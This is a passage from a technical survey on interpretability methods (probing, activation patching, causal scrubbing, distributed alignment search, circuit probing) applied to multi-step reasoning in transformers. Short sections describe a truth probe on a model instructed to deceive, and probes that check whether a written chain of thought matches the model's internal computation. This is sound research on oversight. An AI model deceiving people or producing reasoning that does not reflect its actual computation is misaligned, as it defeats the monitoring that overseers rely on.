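Clamping only the directions of the city's name at the city's token had no effect, so the result cannot come from the city's identity changing along with the country. The model therefore relies on the country at that token. The model makes its prediction at the prompt's last token, but whole swaps there have no effect through layer 20 of 28. The information that determines the capital must reach the last token from other positions after layer 20.

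Someone who had probed only the last token would have concluded correctly that the model computes and uses the country, but would have been wrong about where. The whole-activation swap is enough to show this, and the clamp's lack of effect at the last token adds little. The clamp is useful because it does have an effect at the city's token, where it separates the effect of the country from that of the city.

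The country is also an easy target, since 99% of its directions remain after the copy is removed. To test the clamp in a second setting, Shalev Merin trained five small transformers on arithmetic in which an unwritten value becomes available eight tokens before the model needs it, with filler tokens in between. The clamp detected the value in all five. A probe read the value at the filler tokens with 63 to 100% accuracy, although nothing used it there. The operation swap also gave a positive result at those tokens, so it can detect that a value is present but not that the model uses it.

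### Cases that remain undecided

Ouro-1.4B is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it answers. Shalev Merin gave it problems of the form $m+n-c$ and $m-n-c$ and looked for the result of the first step just before the model wrote the last digit of its answer. On the addition problems, the sum explained 0.6% of the remaining variance and the difference 0.4%. On the subtraction problems, the shares were 0.1% and 0.8%. This gives $I/N \approx 0.64$, well above the threshold, although the shares are tiny compared with the 11 to 15% that a value explains where a model is about to write it.

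Even this does not show that Ouro computed the first step. That step's result always equals the final answer plus $c$, so a model that had the answer and a copy of $c$ could produce the same pattern. Clamping the value changed the digit Ouro wrote in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's own directions. These results leave open whether Ouro uses the first step's result.

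Shalev Merin also used Qwen2.5-7B to retest Kudo and colleagues' claim that models compute sub-answers only while writing the chain of thought. The problems took forms such as "A=1+B, B=4+1; A=?". When the model had to answer directly, several weaker tests suggested that it had computed B early. An ordinary probe read B at the last prompt token with up to 58% accuracy, against 20% for guessing the most common digit. The two digits in B's equation were also combined beyond the copy ceiling at every position tested. But swapping the whole activation at the last prompt token had no effect on the answer.

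A stronger test used pairs of problems with the same answer but different values of B. For example, A=1+B with B=4+1 and A=3+B with B=2+1 both give 6. If the model uses the second problem's B in the first, it will compute 1+3 and answer 4, which is wrong for both problems. Shalev Merin swapped the activations after every layer at all five positions between B's equation and the token just before the answer. The answer computed from the other problem's B appeared in only 0.2 to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88 to 90% after a swap at the digit that differed. The model was evidently not carrying B as a separate value from its equation to the answer, which fits Kudo and colleagues' account.

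Pairs with equal answers can't show whether the model carries a finished answer. When the answers differed, the same swap produced the partner's answer in about 8% of pairs, below the 10% that Shalev Merin had required for a positive result. Most of the effect came from the "=" sign near the end. The operand tokens kept their influence until layer 23 of 28, so the model seems to combine the numbers late. A memorised table of digit combinations would give the same results in these tests.

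The tests could not settle whether the model held B beforehand when it used a chain of thought. In a shortened format, swapping the activation at the end of B's equation changed the B that the model wrote in 96% of pairs. Swapping only the copied digit's directions also changed it in 96% of pairs, compared with 2% for B's own directions. When the chain restated the equation, as in Kudo and colleagues' format, swapping the whole activation from layer 12 on never changed the written B, though this check covered only 40 pairs. The retest also covered only one of the nine models in the original study.

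### Which parts of a probe affect the answer

A probe's direction can affect behaviour as a whole while many of its parts do nothing. *Decodability is Not Causality* examines this with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. The model judged factual statements as true or false under an instruction to deceive. With an SAE, the researchers approximated the probe's score as

$$w^{\top}x \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^{\top}d_i),$$

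where $w$ is the probe's weight vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its activation. They ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used the size of $w^{\top}d_i$, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. The other used the gradient of the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False", which estimates how much a small change in the feature would move the answer.

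The two rankings shared only 22 of their top 200 features. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe changed the answer for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The features that ranked highly only for the probe affected the probe's score more than the shared features did.

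Part of the gap arises because the shared features were selected for their estimated effect on the answer. When half of the statements are used to rank the features and the other half to test them, the gap also shrinks, to 12.2% for shared features against 8.5%. In a sample of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed "True" to "False" 86 times and "False" to "True" four times, without making the answers more accurate. These features evidently make the model more likely to answer "True", whether or not that is correct.

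The ranking by $w^{\top}d_i$ ignores whether a feature is active, and an inactive feature contributes nothing to the probe's score however well it aligns with the probe. When the researchers also took activation into account, removing 16 features changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned features and 13% for 16 shared features. The probe could therefore be used to identify features that matter, provided the ranking used activations as well as the probe's weights.

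All these results concern a single true-or-false answer. The task has no intermediate value, so they do not bear directly on multi-step reasoning.

### Steering the heads that decode correctness

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) compared ways of choosing which attention heads to steer on mathematical problems. They first told a model to answer many problems directly and recorded every head's output at the last prompt token. For each head, the difference between its average output on correctly and incorrectly answered problems gives a direction $\theta_h$. Steering adds a multiple of $\theta_h$ to the output of each of eight chosen heads while the model answers new problems.

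An older method chooses the heads on which a probe best predicts whether the answer will be correct. In this comparison, it lowered accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 40.8% to 23.6%. The exception was the same model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where accuracy rose from 66.8% to 73.8%.

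Dutta and colleagues instead choose heads by their effect on the first token of the answer. Let $p_{+}$ and $p_{-}$ be the frequencies of first tokens in correct and incorrect answers. Each head gets the score

$$s_h = (p_{+} - p_{-})^{\top}\, W_U\, W_O^{h}\, \sigma_h\, \theta_h,$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the spread of the head's outputs along $\theta_h$, $W_O^h$ writes the head's output into the residual stream, and $W_U$ turns the stream into token scores. A high score means that steering the head favours tokens with which correct answers tend to begin. Steering the eight best heads improved accuracy in all nine combinations. The paper gives the average gain on GSM8K as 16 percentage points, although its figures for the three models, gains of 17, 14 and 39 points, average 23.

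Correct answers mostly began with "To", as in "To find the total", and incorrect ones with a dollar sign, which opens a formula. The selection rule therefore looks for heads that can make the model begin with "To", after which it usually writes out a derivation. This suggests that the method finds heads that prompt the model to write out its steps, though Dutta and colleagues describe it as finding where reasoning happens. In one problem, Mary collects milk from 30 sheep, half of which give 1 kg and half 2 kg. Llama's direct answer for the total was 15 kg. With steering, it wrote out both products, added them and reached 45. Steering also lengthened its GSM8K answers from 93 to 143 tokens on average.

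The position of the heads supports this interpretation. The score is close to zero in the first two thirds of the network and rises sharply at the end. In one configuration for Llama-3.1-8B, all the chosen heads were in the last of its 32 layers. No later attention head can use the output of a head in the last layer, so steering there can influence later steps only through the tokens that the model produces. The heads work more like a switch that starts a derivation, which the rest of the network then carries out as it writes a chain of thought.

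The paper's controls are consistent with both interpretations. On MATH-500, accuracy was 45.0% when steering the chosen heads and 41.1% when steering random heads from the same layers. On GSM8K, accuracy was 65.0% without steering, 82.9% with steering, and 46.8% with the direction reversed. These results show that the choice of heads and the sign of the direction matter, but a switch that favours or discourages a written derivation would produce the same pattern. Forcing the unsteered model to begin with "To" and measuring how much of the gain appears could separate the two interpretations.

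Steering the best-decoding heads changed the output a great deal, mostly for the worse, so these heads can affect the answer. Adding a large vector to a head is a different test from removing what a probe reads there. The comparison shows that decoding accuracy was a bad guide to which heads would improve the answers when steered.

### Agreement in one model and disagreement in another

Probes and interventions sometimes agree. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that handle both images and text. They computed the direction between a model's average activations for text and for images, then removed it while the model solved text-only problems. In Chameleon-7B, removing it at the fifth layer lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a task about following directions on a grid but raised accuracy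 on logical expressions by 5.6 points. A probe along this direction also performed best in the layer where removal had the strongest effect.

Probing and removing directions gave different results in BAGEL, a model with one pathway for understanding images and another for generating them. Zhang and colleagues computed a direction for each pathway. Removing the generation direction hurt spatial tasks 16.8 points more than control tasks. A probe restricted to the understanding direction could also read spatial information, with 73% accuracy, but removing that direction did not hurt spatial tasks more than control tasks.

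They propose three measurements to explain such differences:

- Concentration is the average share of an activation's squared length that lies along the direction. It turns out to be a poor guide to importance. In Chameleon-7B the share was only 0.14% after subtraction of the average activation, yet removing the direction had a large effect.
- Alignment compares the direction that a probe reads with the direction that affects the output. BAGEL's understanding direction nearly coincides with the one along which activations vary most, so it probably mixes spatial information with much else.
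- Semantic location asks which contrast between inputs reveals a direction that the model uses. In the larger Chameleon-30B, a text-image direction computed from the token vectors had no selective effect. When the researchers recomputed it from real images in full sequences, removing it hurt the grid task 33.2 points more than the control.

The Chameleon-30B result is a reason to be cautious about negative results in general, because a failed intervention may only mean that the researcher removed the wrong direction. The measurements help describe these cases afterwards, but they cover too few models to establish that they could predict the result in a new one.

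Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, found a similar split using facts closer to the steps of a two-hop question. They decoded the larger category something belongs to, such as Japan for Tokyo. To steer the model, they then subtracted the direction for that category and added the direction for another. They counted a success if the model gave the new category a higher probability than the old one. Each cell in the table gives decoding accuracy followed by steering success, both in percent.

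| Model | Locations | Organisms | Research topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76 / 63 | 90 / 65 | 69 / 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 / 65 | 75 / 53 | 53 / 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77 / 55 | 81 / 35 | 62 / 19 |
| Qwen3 14B | 76 / 55 | 80 / 12 | 58 / 12 |

For organisms, decoding worked slightly better in Qwen3 14B than in Llama 3.1 8B, but steering worked far less often in Qwen. In Llama, a decoder that Sakata and colleagues had fitted to one domain often still worked in another, but steering succeeded much less often across domains than within one. The cues that let a decoder generalise are apparently not the ones that determine the model's predictions.

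Sakata and colleagues also tested whether changing one fact changes the facts that follow from it. For locations in Llama 3.1 8B, they edited only the direct parent, for example changing the country of the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco. They then asked separately about the country, region and continent. The model preferred the new country in 30% of cases, the new region in 56% and the new continent in 63%. If the model worked out the continent from the country, we would expect the country to change at least as often as the continent. However, the rates are not strictly comparable because the questions have different candidate answers, and the researchers do not claim that the change passes through each level in turn.

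### What probes are good for

Whether the model uses the information a probe reads matters less when the aim is only to predict what the model will do. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) use probes in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* to check whether a written chain of thought matches the model's internal strategy. In their multiplication task, the chain gives two partial products and then their sum. To test whether the model adds the written numbers, they changed one partial product by up to nine and let the model continue. If the new sum exactly reflected the change, they labelled the problem as one where the model follows its written steps. They then trained a probe to predict this label from the activations just before the sum.

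Such a probe replaces a compute-intensive intervention with a reading from a single run. It doesn't need to read the same variable that the model uses, because its labels come from an intervention and its predictions are tested on held-out problems. Across the study's three tasks, the probes were 83 to 91% accurate on held-out problems.

The same study relies on a stronger assumption for two-hop questions. Hong and colleagues count the intermediate entity as used whenever a probe detects it at the last token of the question's subject, or at the same token in the first written step. For a question about the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse, they probe for Justin Bieber at "Bieber". Detecting the entity there does not establish that the model used it for that question, although the position is a sensible choice because Shalev Merin found the country in use at the corresponding position. In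 32 to 54% of cases, depending on the model, the chain named an entity that the probe did not detect. Hong and colleagues infer that the model probably took a shortcut, but the probe could also have missed an entity that was present.

Probes are also useful for choosing where to intervene. Elazar and colleagues start their own method with probing, because the classifiers supply the directions to remove. Intervening on every position, layer and direction would take a very large number of runs, but a probe can narrow the search using activations saved from ordinary runs. In Chameleon-7B, a probe would have pointed directly to the layer where removal worked best. In the two-hop prompts, it would probably have suggested both the city's token and the last token, and swapping activations at each was enough to distinguish the two.

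## Small transformers trained on reasoning tasks

A small transformer trained on a single task is much easier to study than a pretrained model, because its designers know which values a solution could need and can examine every layer. With a pretrained model, researchers have to guess which intermediate values it might compute, and any of its many heads and MLPs could be involved.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes. The prompt lists the edges, then gives a goal (always a leaf) and the root. The model must output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. It has 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for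 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had not seen.

When a node on the path has two children, only one of them leads to the goal. The model writes no intermediate steps, so it must compute the route in its activations before it outputs the next node.

### Climbing from the goal

Every node except the root has exactly one parent, so it is easier to search upwards from the goal than downwards from the root. Suppose the root, 9, has the children 7 and 1, and the edges 1→5, 5→13 and 13→11 lead to the goal, 11. The model finds its first step as follows:

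1. In layer 1, the attention head joins up each edge. At the second token of 13→11, it adds a vector that encodes 13, so that position now holds both ends of the edge. The same head copies the goal, 11, to the last position of the prompt.
2. In layer 2, the head at the last position attends to the edge that ends in 11 and copies its start, 13.
3. The next heads do the same with each new node. Layer 3 adds 5, layer 4 adds 1 and layer 5 adds 9.
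4. The last position now holds the whole route, and the model outputs 1, the node that follows 9.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that climb the tree deduction heads. An induction head predicts B after a text of the form "A B … A", whereas a deduction head retrieves A after "A B … B". Both depend on an earlier head that moves A to B's position. An induction head uses the moved A to find that position and copies B from it, while a deduction head uses B to find the position and copies the moved A. The paper's appendix classifies the link between the two layers as K-composition, the same kind found in induction heads. However, its description fits composition through the value input better, because the deduction head copies the moved information.

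Deduction heads also form a chain, since each head searches for what the previous one wrote. The first of the $L$ layers joins edges, so the chain can climb at most $L-1$ edges, which is five in this model. Writing the steps out removes this limit. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a single-layer transformer that finds the path from goal to root by repeatedly attending to the current node's parent and outputting it.

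### Testing the account

Brinkmann and colleagues first trained linear probes on the residual stream before and after layer 1. The table gives their F1 scores.

| What the probe reads | Position | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends of an edge | The edge's second token | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Both ends of an edge | The edge's first token | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| The goal | Nodes in the path | 0.03 | 1.00 |

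The edges differ from tree to tree, so a probe can't learn which node comes before 11. The jump from 0.11 to 1.00 therefore shows that layer 1 moved this information to the second token. The first token's score is low because it cannot attend to the second. The head's weights are consistent with the probe results, since they make each second token attend to the position just before it. These results don't show that later layers use the joined edges to climb the tree.

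To test the climbing itself, Brinkmann and colleagues used a method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the work of an AI safety organisation. Causal scrubbing replaces an activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. Here the hypothesis is that the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node $\ell-1$ edges above the goal. The layer 3 head should then give an interchangeable output on any two trees with the same node two edges above the goal, however much the trees differ elsewhere. The score is the share of the model's performance that survives the replacement:

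$$L_{\mathrm{CS}} = \frac{L_{\mathrm{scrubbed}} - L_{\mathrm{random}}}{L_{\mathrm{model}} - L_{\mathrm{random}}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{model}}$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\mathrm{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the replacement, and $L_{\mathrm{random}}$ is the loss of a model that gives every token the same score. The result is 1 if the replacement does no harm, 0 if the model does no better than guessing, and negative if it becomes confidently wrong.

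For paths of up to five edges, scrubbing recovered close to 100% of the model's performance. This is much stronger evidence than the probes give, because it shows that the other differences between the two trees have almost no effect through these heads. An ordinary ablation would only have shown that the heads matter.

Plausible explanations can do badly on this test. When Redwood Research scrubbed a two-layer model according to the standard account of induction heads, the model kept only 35% of its performance. The figure rose to 86% after the researchers let the heads match three consecutive tokens and added other pathways to the hypothesis. The method also cannot distinguish two variables that always vary together in the data.

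### Paths longer than five edges

On longer paths, the deduction account still explained most of what the first four heads do. Scrubbing the last two heads made the model predict wrong nodes with high confidence, so those heads must be doing something that account doesn't cover.

In one of the paper's example trees, the root again has the children 7 and 1, but the goal is nine edges away. Five climbing steps from the goal reach node 15, which is still three levels below 1. The model handles such cases partly by preparing pieces of the route in advance. It uses positions in the edge list that hold nothing useful, such as commas, or whose information it has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. Each one climbs from some node while the last position climbs from the goal. If a register token has climbed from 15 to 1, the last position can attach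 that piece to its own chain. The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so their starting nodes can't depend on it, and most start from the same node in every tree when possible.

A probe on the register tokens after layer 4 recovered the expected pieces of path with an F1 of 0.93. Replacing the activations at these positions with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but a significant effect on longer ones. The probe shows that the pieces are present, and the patching shows that the model relies on these positions for paths too long for the deduction heads to handle alone.

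The last two heads also apply a fallback rule that favours children of the current node that aren't leaves. Brinkmann and colleagues inferred the mechanism from the weights. The heads attend to every edge except those that start at the current node, and each attended edge lowers the score of the node where it ends and raises the score of the node where it starts. These effects cancel for most nodes, but leaves elsewhere in the tree only have their scores lowered, and the current node's non-leaf children only have theirs raised. The rule can't choose between 7 and 1 in the example because both have children.

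When the researchers left the contributions of edges and register tokens to the last two heads out of the scrubbing, the model kept most of its performance on paths of all lengths. This fits their account, but it does not test what those contributions represent, because the researchers did not alter them. The analysis also covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although the model was trained on shuffled lists.

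### Comparing a network with a program

Brinkmann and colleagues could assign one step to each head because every layer had only one. In other networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons that also encode other things. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether such a network implements a given program. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used it on language models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The test has four steps:

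1. Write a program that solves the task, with named intermediate variables.
2. Propose an alignment, which says where in the network each variable is.
3. Take two inputs, a base and a source. In the program, run the base input with one variable set to its value on the source. In the network, make the corresponding swap of activations.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree. The share of pairs on which they do is the interchange intervention accuracy.

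The second step is the difficult one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example of how it can go wrong. A network with two neurons computes "p and q" for inputs that are 0 or 1:

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, \qquad \text{true if } h_1 + h_2 > 1.8.$$

Suppose we align $p$ with the first neuron. The base is $(0,1)$ and the source is $(1,1)$. Setting $p$ to 1 in the program gives "true". In the network, replacing $h_1$ with its source value changes it from −0.34 to 0.60, so the sum is $0.60+0.94=1.54$ and the output is "false". The alignment fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs. Rotating the pair of activations by 20 degrees separates the inputs, and swapping only the rotated coordinate for $p$ gives $0.60+1.28=1.88$, so the output is "true".

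Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by gradient descent with the network's weights fixed. The rotation assigns one or more directions to each variable, and the test swaps only the part of the activation along those directions, as Shalev Merin's clamp does. The clamp takes its directions from how activations vary with the candidate value, while DAS chooses directions that make the network's outputs match the program's. Critics argue that such a search can be too flexible, and Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could raise the score of a random network if its hidden layer was far larger than its input.

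Even a perfect score does not show that a network has computed a variable. Geiger and colleagues trained one network to decide whether two pairs of objects share the same relation, equal or unequal. DAS found directions for the two equality relations with 100% accuracy, and the researchers could not find a part of the direction for one pair's equality that encoded which object came first. In BERT, trained to judge sentences that differ in a single word, DAS also found a perfect alignment for whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "animal". But this representation split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. Replacing both words also replaces the relation between them, so the test succeeded even though BERT had stored only the words' identities.

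### Adding one in binary

Causal abstraction is most useful when there is an independent reason to expect a particular program. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, took theirs from a proof that a two-layer transformer can add one to a binary number. For each output position $k$, the program computes

$$B_k = b_k, \qquad C_k = b_{k+1} \wedge \dots \wedge b_n, \qquad Y_k = B_k \oplus C_k.$$

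The program retrieves the input bit, checks whether all the lower bits are 1 (the carry), and flips the bit if they are. To add one to 1011, for example, it keeps the first bit because one of the lower bits is 0, and flips the other three, which gives 1100.

The proof shows that a transformer can run this program, but training might produce a different solution. Lu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 404,000 parameters, and it learned to increment unseen numbers of up to 24 bits without error. They ran DAS at four places in the network, allowing one direction per variable. The table gives interchange intervention accuracies for 16-bit numbers, where chance is 0.50.

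| Place in the network | Input bit | Carry | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 attention | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| After layer 1 MLP | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| After layer 2 attention | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| After layer 2 MLP | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

As the theory predicts, retrieving the bit scored highest in attention, while computing the carry and computing the output scored highest in MLPs. All three scores passed the researchers' threshold of 0.95, whereas an untrained network scored about 0.50 on each. During training, the scores rose in the order in which the program uses the variables, thousands of steps after the network had memorised its training examples. The network's accuracy on unseen numbers rose over the same period.

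Linear probes decoded all three variables with at least 97% accuracy, but when Lu and colleagues swapped activations along the probes' directions, interchange accuracy was only 68% to 82%. A probe learns the direction that best separates its labels, and later layers may use a different one.

The three confirmations are not equally informative. A high score for the output bit after the last MLP is almost guaranteed, because the network only has to read off its answer at that point. The carry's score of 0.96 after the first MLP is more informative, because the network still has to combine the carry with the bit.

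Two other results are puzzling. A carry should raise the model's score for "1" if the bit is 0 and lower it if the bit is 1. Only a linear readout follows the last MLP, so a swap along one direction there should not reliably produce both effects, yet the carry scored 0.92. In another control, Lu and colleagues replaced the program's last operation with "and". The output's score fell to 0.52, as expected, but the scores for the input bit and the carry did not change. By the measure's definition, they should have fallen too, because the program's predictions for those swaps also depend on its last operation. The reported scores may therefore not match that definition exactly.

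### Searching the weights for a computation

DAS needs a complete program. Circuit probing, which Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) introduced in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, needs only one suspected variable. It looks for the weights that compute the variable, in this way:

1. Choose one attention block or MLP and keep its weights fixed.
2. Train a mask that switches individual neurons on or off. Training rewards masks for which the block's outputs are similar when the variable has the same value and different when it does not, and it penalises large circuits.
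3. Store one output for each value and classify new outputs by the nearest stored one. High accuracy suggests that the selected neurons compute the variable.
4. Remove those neurons from the full model and measure the damage.

Lepori and colleagues tested circuit probing on a one-layer transformer trained to compute the remainder when $a^2+b$ is divided by 113. The model needs $a^2$ but not $b^2$. Linear probes decoded both with 100% accuracy from early in training, because anything that identifies $b$ also determines $b^2$. Circuit probing found $a^2$, with accuracy that grew gradually before the model began to generalise. It scored 54.9% for $b^2$, where chance is 50% because two values of $b$ share each square and one of them is the stored example.

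Amnesic probing, which deletes linear information, gave the wrong answer for $b^2$. Accuracy dropped only because removing every linear trace of $b^2$ also removes $b$. Step 4 of circuit probing, the ablation, would also have been misleading on its own, since removing the neurons selected for $b^2$ destroyed the model's performance. The ablation is informative only when step 3 has succeeded. Choosing a mask is a form of training, so the search could in principle assemble a computation that the full model never performs. Its failure on $b^2$ is some evidence that this did not happen here.

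Comparison with an untrained network is another check on probes in small models. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences produced by a process with four hidden states, for which the ideal estimate of the current state is known exactly. In the easiest setting, a linear probe recovered this estimate with an $R^2$ of 0.925 (a perfect fit would be 1), but a probe on an untrained transformer did about as well. Replacing an activation in the trained model changed its predictions more when the replacement came from a different state than when it came from the same one. This intervention gave evidence that the model uses the state information, which the probe could not.

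### How far the findings carry over

The tree model shows that ordinary training can produce a circuit that computes intermediate values and uses them within a single forward pass. It doesn't show that large language models contain the same circuit, which Brinkmann and colleagues say remains unclear. They point out that their prompts use different tokens for a node depending on whether it starts or ends an edge. Ordinary text has no such markers. Adhikari's explanation for the simpler name-task circuits may also apply here, since a pretrained model must handle many other tasks.

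Small transformers can learn different algorithms for similar tasks. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), another six-layer transformer with one head per layer learned to find paths in graphs where a node can have several parents. The model computes the set of nodes reachable from each node, for all nodes in parallel, and each layer merges these sets. The distance covered can therefore grow exponentially with depth, whereas a chain of deduction heads gains one edge per layer. The two models differ in their training data and in which positions each token can attend to, so it is unclear why they learned different algorithms.

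Small circuits can also contain unexpected parts. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports on two five-layer transformers trained to do two-hop induction. Besides the four expected units, the search found extra ones that raised accuracy but are not part of any standard account of induction.

The methods can be applied to larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used a version of DAS on Alpaca, a language model with billions of parameters, and Lepori and colleagues used circuit probing on GPT-2. In GPT-2 small, removing the neurons they found in layer 6 made the model worse at matching verbs to singular and plural subjects, while removing random neurons did not. They found no such circuit for verbs in the larger GPT-2 Medium, but they warn that a failed search in a real system does not show that the computation is absent. Lu and colleagues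 leave open whether larger networks devote one direction to each variable.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, was more pessimistic in a later comment on Redwood Research's post. He wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and that probably nobody would. Another researcher replied that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under causal scrubbing.

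## Attention-head circuits for reasoning in pretrained models

Researchers have described partial reasoning circuits in general-purpose models with billions of parameters. They usually choose one narrow kind of problem, change one part of the prompt, and use patching to find the attention heads that carry the effect of the change to the output. This method finds only components that respond to the change, so what researchers choose to change partly determines which circuit they find.

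### Choosing a rule and a fact

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) uses short problems in propositional logic. In a typical problem, the rules are "P or Q implies R" and "S implies T", the facts are that P is true, Q is false and S is true, and the model has to find the truth value of R. After a few solved examples, it has to write a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, "P is true", then cites the rule and gives the answer.

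The researchers focused on the first letter of the proof. To write "P", the model has to find the rule that ends in R, look up its premises among the facts and choose the true one, without writing out any intermediate steps. When the models got an "or" problem wrong, they always started with the wrong letter. Mistral-7B wrote correct proofs for about 70% of these problems and Google's Gemma-2-9B for about 83%.

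To find the heads involved, they changed the question from R to T, which changes the correct first letter from P to S. They then patched each head's output from one run into the other and measured how much the model's preference between the two letters shifted. In Gemma-2-9B, they identified 13 heads in four families this way. The last column of the table gives the attention of one typical head per family, as a share of its attention to the current problem.

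| Family | Heads | What it does | Typical attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | At the question's letter, finds the rule that ends in that letter | Over 85% on the rule's conclusion |
| Rule-moving | 3 | Carries this information to the last token | About 50% on the question's letter |
| Fact-processing | 4 | At the last token, looks up the relevant facts | About 60% on the correct fact |
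| Decision | 2 | At the last token, picks out the letter to write | About 80% on the correct letter |

Mistral-7B has the same four families, with 14 heads in total, one of which belongs to two families.

The researchers also patched the queries, keys and values of heads separately, because attention patterns alone would not establish these roles. The rule-moving heads responded only to changes in their values, as expected if they always attend to the question's letter and copy whatever is there. In another test, the researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged. Patching in keys from the swapped prompt had the largest effect on the output at the rule-locating heads, because those heads then attended to the wrong rule.

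They also swapped the truth values of P and Q. In Mistral, patching the keys of one group of heads at the facts moved the model about 34% of the way to the other answer. This group included two of the fact-processing heads. Patching the decision heads' keys there had little effect, but patching the query of one decision head at the last token moved the answer by about 28%. The decision heads therefore seem to get the truth values from earlier heads rather than directly from the facts.

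### What the sufficiency score measures

The researchers then tested whether the circuit $C$ is sufficient by running the model on the original question with every head outside the circuit frozen at its output for the changed question. Let $\Delta$ be the full model's score for P minus its score for S, and $\Delta^{C}$ the same difference when only the heads in $C$ run normally. A ratio $\Delta^{C}/\Delta$ of 1 means the circuit restores the whole preference for P, and −1 means the model prefers S as strongly as the full model prefers P.

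| Heads that run normally | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| The whole circuit | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| All but the rule-locating heads | −1.02 | −0.97 |
| All but the rule-moving heads | −0.99 | −0.40 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| All but the decision heads | −0.89 | −1.11 |

The circuit fails if any one of the families is missing, so each family is necessary within the circuit. The full model may not need every family, because heads that were frozen in this test might otherwise take over, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2 small.

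The score also leaves part of the task untested. A model can prefer P to S just by identifying which rule the question is about. It needs the truth values to choose between P and Q, and the ratio doesn't measure that choice. The figures of 94% and 98% are therefore strong evidence that these heads select the right rule. The evidence that they select the true premise comes from the experiments with swapped truth values.

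The two prompts are identical up to the question, and a transformer processes earlier tokens without access to later ones. Activations at the rules and facts are therefore the same in both runs, so patching cannot reveal any computation the model does there. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues describe the models' reasoning as "lazy" because the circuit mostly becomes active after the question. The comparison doesn't support that description because it could not have detected reasoning before the question. They acknowledge that they define a reasoning circuit narrowly, as the components that are sensitive to the question and strongly affect the answer.

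Like the name circuit, this circuit ends by copying from the prompt, in this case a letter. It comes closer to multi-step reasoning because the model first finds the relevant rule, which determines which facts it looks up next.

A model can solve the same task in a less modular way. The researchers trained a three-layer transformer only on these problems, and it reached 100% accuracy. Its second layer produces a direction that indicates which kind of rule the question is about, and the third layer behaves differently depending on that direction's sign. When they subtracted this direction on questions about the simple rule, the model consistently gave the correct first letter for the other rule. The same layers process facts and construct the answer, without the separate families of attention heads found in Mistral and Gemma.

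### Deduction written out step by step

The analysis by Hong, Dikkala and colleagues went no further than the first letter of a short proof. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) extended the approach to longer chains of thought. Its prompts contain 8 to 18 numbered rules and facts. At each step, the model lists the facts known so far, selects one or two of them as premises, names a rule by its number and writes the conclusion.

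They first measured four models' confidence at each token of a correct chain. Most of the uncertainty came from three decisions: which premise to select, whether to stop selecting premises, and which rule to apply. They then built pairs of clean and corrupted prompts for each decision. The prompts in a pair have the same length and format, but differ by one change that alters the correct decision.

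Suppose Rule 4 is "If I then A", Rule 8 is "If V then Q", and both I and V are known. In the clean chain, the model has just selected I, so the next rule number should be 4, while the corrupted chain has V in the same place, so the number should be 8. For premise selection, the researchers changed one of the given facts. For the decision to stop, they changed the rules so that the premise already selected was no longer enough and the model had to add a second one.

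Let $p$ be the clean prompt and $\tilde p$ the corrupted one, with correct next tokens $t$ and $\tilde t$. Write $\theta(p)[t]$ for the score that the model gives to $t$ on $p$. The unpatched runs give two differences,

$$D = \theta(p)[t] - \theta(p)[\tilde t], \qquad \tilde D = \theta(\tilde p)[t] - \theta(\tilde p)[\tilde t].$$

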